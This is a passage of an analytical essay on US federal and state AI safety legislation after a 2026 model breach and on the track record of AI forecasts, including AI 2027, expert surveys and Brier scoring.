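The most important reply to Johnson's objection is that it applies only to measures that slow development meaningfully. It is a serious objection to a permanent ban on superintelligence, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, but a poor reason to reject incident reporting or outside testing.

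A country that is ahead can also use some of its lead to make its systems safer. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States was leading China "by a pretty good period". He meant this as a reason for confidence in the race. But if he is right, a delay of a few weeks for testing would not end that lead, although a delay of several years might.

A government that fears losing its lead in AI can also slow its rival, most directly by restricting sales of the advanced chips that AI developers need. Yet the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments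 to China. The approvals are hard to reconcile with the view that the United States cannot spare a few weeks for safety, though they do not refute the argument about China.

China's leaders would lose as much as anyone from an AI that nobody could control, so they have their own reasons to want an agreement. But the new dialogue between the US and Chinese governments has not yet produced a limit on development or a published way to verify compliance with one. Until it does, fear of China remains a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone.

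### Who has the authority to act

AI affects employment, defence, energy and much else, so no single committee in Congress is responsible for it. House Democrats discussed a special committee on AI in September. By November some members due to lead existing committees were lobbying against it to protect their authority, according to Lau and colleagues.

Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should override state ones, which lawyers call *preemption*. Companies say they cannot work under fifty sets of rules. Representative Kat Cammack, a Republican, called the issue "one of the most difficult things that we navigate" in WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Republicans usually prefer to leave regulation to the states, but several of their House leaders support broad bans on state AI laws. Many Democrats oppose such bans, as do Republicans who put states' rights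 first.

The federal government has discouraged states from regulating AI while passing no law of its own. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill passed a House committee with no votes against it. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator from his own party by 69.5% to 30.5%. The AI bill alone can't explain his win, but Utah's Republican voters did not punish him for it.

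Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled. The campaign group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

### California's two bills

California is the best example of how changing what politicians are asked to do can change whether they act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill on catastrophic AI risk and signed another a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the first, SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several leading investors opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress.

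| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers above the same computing threshold with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take "reasonable care" to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Off switch | Required | Not required |
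| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties linked to the cost of training | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended openness, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

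Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not fully explain why he vetoed it but signed SB 53, since SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them. The biggest difference is that SB 1047 would have made companies responsible for preventing a catastrophe and let the state sue them if they were careless, while SB 53 mainly requires them to explain what they are doing about the risk. Anthropic had offered only qualified support for SB 1047, but it endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The experts' report also gave Newsom a reason to sign that he had not had in 2024, so the companies' opposition to SB 1047 may not have been decisive.

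Newsom's two decisions left the state with a law that gives it information about dangerous models but no power to stop one. Part of the stronger bill has since reappeared in Illinois, which will require yearly independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

### Congress after the Hugging Face breach

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, members of the House introduced two bills. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, was proposed by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

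The bill may not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that it applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The two published an earlier draft in June, so the breach cannot have inspired the bill.

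Most members of Congress paid little attention to AI risk until September. Lawmakers and aides told Sanger and Volz that many members had thought of AI mainly in connection with data centres. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and lawmakers rushed out proposals the next day. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency, Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the breach. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by the Hindustan Times, said that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before.

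When asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, Trump said, "No, I don't have any," and that he worried about losing the race. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" two days later. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he also called the issue a "hoax". Johnson said the next day that fears of extinction were overstated and that the companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

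Other Republicans had different reasons for not acting. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, cited limited time and other priorities. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. On 16 September John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to use unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, to pass his bill requiring an off switch. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he had said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

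Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the AI "kill switch" bill, asking whether doctors would have to build an off switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay. Paul had a fair point about the bill's loose wording, but Congress could have addressed it without a new committee by limiting the rule to the largest models, as Lieu and Moran had done.

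The House left Washington the same day, and most members did not expect to return until after the election. According to McDaniel, Republicans wanted to campaign because they were in danger of losing their majority, and some hoped to avoid awkward votes, including one on impeaching the defence secretary. McDaniel also points out that Congress had been slow for years on subjects unrelated to AI, and had not passed its regular spending bills in anything like the normal way since the 2019 financial year. Democrats called for immediate action, but WBOI reports that they seemed ready to wait for the majority they expected to win.

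Democrats won Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan no longer had much reason to hurry. On 19 November she published changes that would let states keep stricter laws than the federal one, and she was also planning stronger rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the stronger bill was losing its Republican sponsor.

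Two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). By early December, none of the three main bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. But members of Congress had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final law, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

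The new Democratic majorities are also too small to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach the two-thirds required in each. Trump has said he favours off switches, and he might sign a narrow bill. He is much less likely to accept one that lets the government limit how fast companies develop AI.

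### Whether the breach was a focusing event

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that pushes a neglected issue onto the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, added that the event must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers must learn of it at about the same time. John Kingdon had argued in 1984 that such an event leads to a law only if somebody already has a workable proposal and the political mood and the people in power favour it. He called the short period when all these conditions are met a *policy window*.

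The oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills. After the accident, Americans saw pictures of oil-covered birds and beaches, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition fairly well, but it had little effect at first. Two House members responded within days, while most of Congress took notice only seven weeks later, when Coxon resigned. Although the resignation did no harm and revealed no new accident, it gave politicians a person to listen to and a claim they could repeat, whereas the breach killed nobody and produced no pictures. This is consistent with Schiff and Schiff's finding that a story engages legislators at least as well as expert information.

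Sanger and Volz contrast the response to AI warnings with the months after 11 September 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the government had to act on even a 1% chance that terrorists would obtain a nuclear weapon. In 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Congress adjourned without acting. Officials in 2001 had no better estimate of the danger they faced than anyone has of the danger from AI, but they had just seen thousands of people die.

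Kingdon's conditions explain more of what happened in the autumn. The problem had become visible and the proposals existed, but the president and the Speaker opposed them and the session was nearly over. The election then removed one of these obstacles. However, the theory can explain any result afterwards, since people can say the window opened if a law passes and closed if none does. A rough standard to set in advance is the seventeen months Congress took to respond to the oil spill. The same interval after the Hugging Face breach would end in December 2027.

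Attention to the warnings may not last. In December 2026 both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thought Congress might act on exports before the new members arrived. The first federal law to follow the autumn's warnings could therefore slow Chinese developers without placing requirements on American ones.

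## Overconfidence and the record of forecasts about AI

*Overconfidence* means more certainty than the evidence or the forecaster's record justifies, so people can be overconfident about safety as easily as about danger. A senator who postpones a vote on frontier AI until next year is relying on a forecast that nothing irreversible will happen first, and one who wants a vote this week is relying on a more pessimistic forecast. AI forecasters have made bad errors in both directions.

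### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers use the word for three different mistakes, and Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that studies often confuse them:

- *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who expects five right answers out of ten and gets three.
- *Overplacement* is wrongly believing that you are better than other people.
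- *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate.

Different forms of overconfidence do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own results but also believe, wrongly, that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their results but believe, wrongly, that they did better than others. Overprecision, which is being too sure that one's answers are accurate, is more persistent. In a typical test, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, and the right answer falls inside the range less than half the time.

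Overprecision matters most for forecasts. Someone who insists that AGI will arrive by 2029 is overprecise if the evidence also fits 2050, and so is someone who rules out any date before 2050. Overplacement matters when a government chooses between advisers, because a researcher may wrongly assume that building AI makes them better than an economist at predicting its effects. Overestimation is a particular risk for company heads, who often forecast how quickly their own staff will succeed.

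### How to score a forecast

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single outcome is very little evidence of calibration, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time.

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that is still widely used. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared difference between that number and the stated probability. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 1. A forecaster's *Brier score* is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better.

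Suppose 100 events each have a 60% chance of happening, and 60 of them do. A forecaster who always says 95% scores only 0.0025 on each of those 60, but 0.9025 on each of the other 40, for an average of about 0.36.

| What the forecaster always says | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.49 |

If the events happen with frequency f and the forecaster always says p, the average squared error is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The first term comes from chance, and no constant forecast can reduce it. The second is the penalty for bad calibration. The forecaster who said 95% was right that the events were more likely than not, but did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time.

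Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. If 60% of the events in a set happen, someone who forecasts 60% for every event is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones will happen. Someone who could tell would get a perfect score of 0.

### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 they were still far from that. In the late 1950s he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty years for one to beat the reigning champion in a match.

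In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software has since matched specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting certain abnormalities on a scan, but hospitals still want radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 50% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, which is one part of a radiologist's job.

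Forecasts about self-driving cars failed repeatedly. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo has offered the public driverless rides since 2020, but only in certain cities. Cars could handle ordinary roads fairly early, but engineers then spent years on rare situations.

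Musk also predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year." The review *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. The AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025, which the review grades as false. McLau's forecast deserves a milder judgement, because someone who gives 60% chances expects to be wrong four times in ten. Its squared error is 0.36, compared with 1 for a forecast made with certainty.

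### What Armstrong and Sotala and Tetlock measured

People remember these forecasts because they failed, so these examples don't show how often AI forecasts fail. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to look at the whole record. They took 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, all made since 1950, from a larger collection of statements about the technology. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the recent predictions looked much like the old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

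Many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala mostly measured how far ahead people placed AI. If people have been saying "twenty years" since 1960, the figure probably depends little on the state of the technology. But people who expect AI in two centuries rarely write about it, which would make the typical published date earlier. Armstrong and Sotala also claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this to a spreadsheet error, and both agreed with her, so the finding is no longer evidence against experts.

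From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for more than 27,000 forecasts about politics and economics, such as whether a country's government would fall or its debt would rise. On average, the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that the present trend would continue. Those who explained events with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas, particularly when they forecast far ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

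Tetlock then helped run a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency held from 2011 to 2015, and found that some volunteers were consistently much better than others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the *superforecasters* in present-day studies as people who either ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of that tournament or did very well on a public website for similar questions. Most of those questions concerned world politics and had answers within about a year. The results are good evidence of skill at such questions, but Tetlock did not test whether anyone could predict the arrival of a new technology decades ahead.

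### Forecasts that came too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probability they had assigned to what happened.

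| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad alone, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score about 0.95, nearly the worst possible. But the four results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because language models improved faster than people expected, and that one misjudgement could spoil all four forecasts.

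The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, as Tetlock's experts had failed to do decades earlier, although taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

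The Forecasting Research Institute has since found similar errors. In late 2025 the median expert on its panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress. The GPT-5.2 score calls for some caution because, according to a note below the article, the set had only 15 problems, so each one counts for almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them.

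A later forecast nearly came true before the survey had closed. METR measures AI models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

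Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2025 they tended to expect higher benchmark scores than the models achieved, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A forecaster who scored her own 2025 predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Policymakers therefore cannot correct expert forecasts just by making every predicted date earlier.

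### AI 2027 as a test case

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues stated that their goal was accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI.

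Part of his reputation came from a similar forecast in 2021, which covered the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, an article on his co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, praises it warmly but lists some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, well before he had expected. The surge of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. The forecast was impressive, but many people publish predictions, and readers hear mostly about the ones that come true.

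*AI 2027* has included a note since November 2025 explaining that 2027 was the *modal* forecast, meaning the most likely single year for AGI, and that the median forecasts were somewhat later. The difference can be large. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% for later years or never. Their modal year is 2027, but their median is 2029, and they see a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

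A detailed story is also much less likely than its most important claim. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author of the scenario, acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through specific events is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. That is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but the title *AI 2027* still put a date on the story, and someone who read only the title could easily mistake a possible future for a firm prediction.

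In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, developments the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen months.

- They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
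- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their $18 billion.
- A company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's coding time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published. The graph contained an error, and the growth was almost exactly on pace with a corrected version.

The authors graded themselves, so they chose what to count. They seem to have been fairly strict in that choice. Averaging every prediction separately would have given 75%, but they rejected that figure because almost half of the predictions were about computing power. They were more generous with the story, judging most of it to be on pace even though, for example, they had given the leading company a lead of three to nine months and now think it was two months at most.

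In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. The new estimate is not directly comparable with the old one, because the group had dropped some earlier predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also admitted two clear misses. China had not, as far as the group knew, merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey showed no rise in how much the American public cared about AI.

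Their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| February 2026 | AI can do all of a company's coding | Kokotajlo's median 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI can replace all of a company's human researchers | Probably 2027, in every author's view |

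The April revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecast is the most striking because it puts a harder milestone closer than the easier one was in the spring. In August, even Kokotajlo gave this harder milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### The evidence behind the November forecasts

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason for the change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026)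 calculated that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

Critics accuse *AI 2027* of exaggeration, but by their own account its authors had been too confident that progress would be slower. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident because three methods of extrapolation gave similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement was weak support. In such a case, a forecaster should widen the range as well as move the date.

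The surprise may also be smaller than it looks. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24 times, not 1.7. Outsiders cannot check which figure is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

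The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models handle the companies' own research tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The original *AI 2027* curve overestimates these lengths by a factor of more than 100. METR had already warned that an expert might finish its test tasks up to ten times faster than the people whose times it used, which would explain part of the gap but not most of it.

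Naam's figures and METR's can both be correct. A researcher who can hand an AI assistant hundreds of short tasks may work much faster, even if nobody can trust it with a long one. But Naam's evidence weakens any argument that uses the length of benchmark tasks to predict how soon AI will do research alone. Measurement is also becoming less reliable, a problem raised in METR's own update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

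### How far definitions explain the disagreement about AGI

Forecasts of AGI now range from next year to the second half of the century. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none seemed especially reliable. The blogger Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people are often forecasting different things.

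| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI a company would rather rely on than on any human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
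| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

Definitions and wording affect forecasts. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the middle estimate for automating every occupation was 56 years later than the one for machines that could do every task. The Institute's question also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI exists, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance of that happening this century. Combining the median answers into a single forecast gives an even chance of AGI by about 2057, rather than 2050. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

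But definitions cannot explain the largest gap in the table. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance to their very capable system before 2028, while the Institute's median expert gives about 20% by 2039 to a system that only has to beat nine professionals in ten. The forecast with the earlier date thus requires a more capable system. The Institute's limit on cost, its requirement of agreement and the six months between the forecasts might account for a few years. Most of the rest is real disagreement, largely about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

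Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that a forecaster may expect AGI to be far off because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Higher scores should change the first forecaster's mind much more than the second's.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon reach its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability at about 6%, well before METR's report. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all but wanted a more precise one, because people cannot score a forecast until they agree on what would make it correct.

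### Whether good short-run forecasters are right about catastrophe

The 2022 tournament partly tested whether forecasters who did well on AI benchmark questions also agreed about the long-term danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The most accurate participants were neither consistently more worried nor consistently less worried than the rest, so governments have little basis for using that accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

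Skill at short-run forecasts may still help in judging the risk of catastrophe. Only 38 questions had answers, and many were about things that change slowly, so luck could hide a modest relationship. But officials have no evidence yet that a good short-run record makes a forecaster better at judging that risk. There is also good reason to doubt it, since a catastrophe depends on what companies and governments do as well as on how quickly models improve.

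The record of benchmark forecasts can still test part of an argument about AI risk. Anyone who dismissed the danger in 2022 because they thought AI was decades from winning a mathematics gold medal now needs another reason, but the medal does not weaken the case of someone who dismissed it because they expect companies to keep AI under control. Similarly, if *AI 2027* proves right about automated research, its timeline will be more credible, but that will not show that the resulting systems would turn against people.

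Forecasts of catastrophe are also very hard to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and the ten years pass safely. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.000001, both excellent. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the second by only about 53 to 47. A catastrophe would strongly favour the first forecaster, but by then it would be too late to act on the forecast.

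Forecasters who give no number are harder still to judge. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this forecast as an outlier even among people who fear AI. If May 2027 passes without either event, his critics will probably call it a false alarm, and he can reply that a reasonable chance was never a certainty. If he had said 5% or 40%, people could add the result to his record.

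## How overconfident forecasts affect policy

A confident forecast can influence policy in four ways. If the six months in Paul Christiano's forecast pass without a disaster, people may hold it against the next researcher who gives a warning. A confident denial of danger can justify delay or cuts, and a confident early date can justify a race. Audiences that like certainty may also listen most to people who are too sure. But politicians may choose a policy first and then find a forecast to support it, so it matters whether the forecast or the policy came first.

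### GPT-2 and the warning people remember

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, and automated spam and phishing. It calls the limited release an experiment and adds that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

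OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model that November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, and no wave of fake news followed. The warning looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but people have since used better models for every purpose on OpenAI's list.

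People remember OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as stronger than it was. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI was ridiculed even though it had hedged its warning. At the time, the digital-rights group EFF criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival research institute, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

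In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had withheld a model since GPT-2 in 2019. Gary Marcus compared the two cases in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* and accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle". The Decoder thought the comparison unfair because Anthropic could point to thousands of security flaws that Mythos had found in operating systems and browsers.

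Critics could therefore cite GPT-2 against a later warning, but there is little sign that it changed what governments did. Marcus had doubted such claims for years and would probably have objected anyway. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Officials would have had little reason to do that if they thought the company's warnings were only advertising.

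### What David Sacks said the "Doomers" had predicted

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". *Doomer* is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post, in which Sacks attributes several predictions to these people without naming any of them.

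| Prediction, according to Sacks | Who had said something like it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leading model would improve itself and quickly become a godlike superintelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008; Nick Bostrom in 2014, as one possibility; *AI 2027*, for 2027 | AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, but there is no superintelligence |
| It would leave its rivals far behind | The same people, with a lead of only months in *AI 2027* | Several companies remain close together |
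| One all-knowing model would take all the value | Partly Bostrom, who discussed a single AI gaining control of the world | Many models and products compete |
| Job losses would be apocalyptic | Dario Amodei, in milder terms: half of entry-level office jobs could go within one to five years of May 2025 | No collapse in employment |

Sacks was right about competition, and *AI 2027* has since accepted that it overestimated the leader's advantage. His scepticism about jobs has also held up so far. Sam Altman has said that the industry was "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (quoted in Wolfe, 2026, *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*). But Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so nobody can judge it yet.

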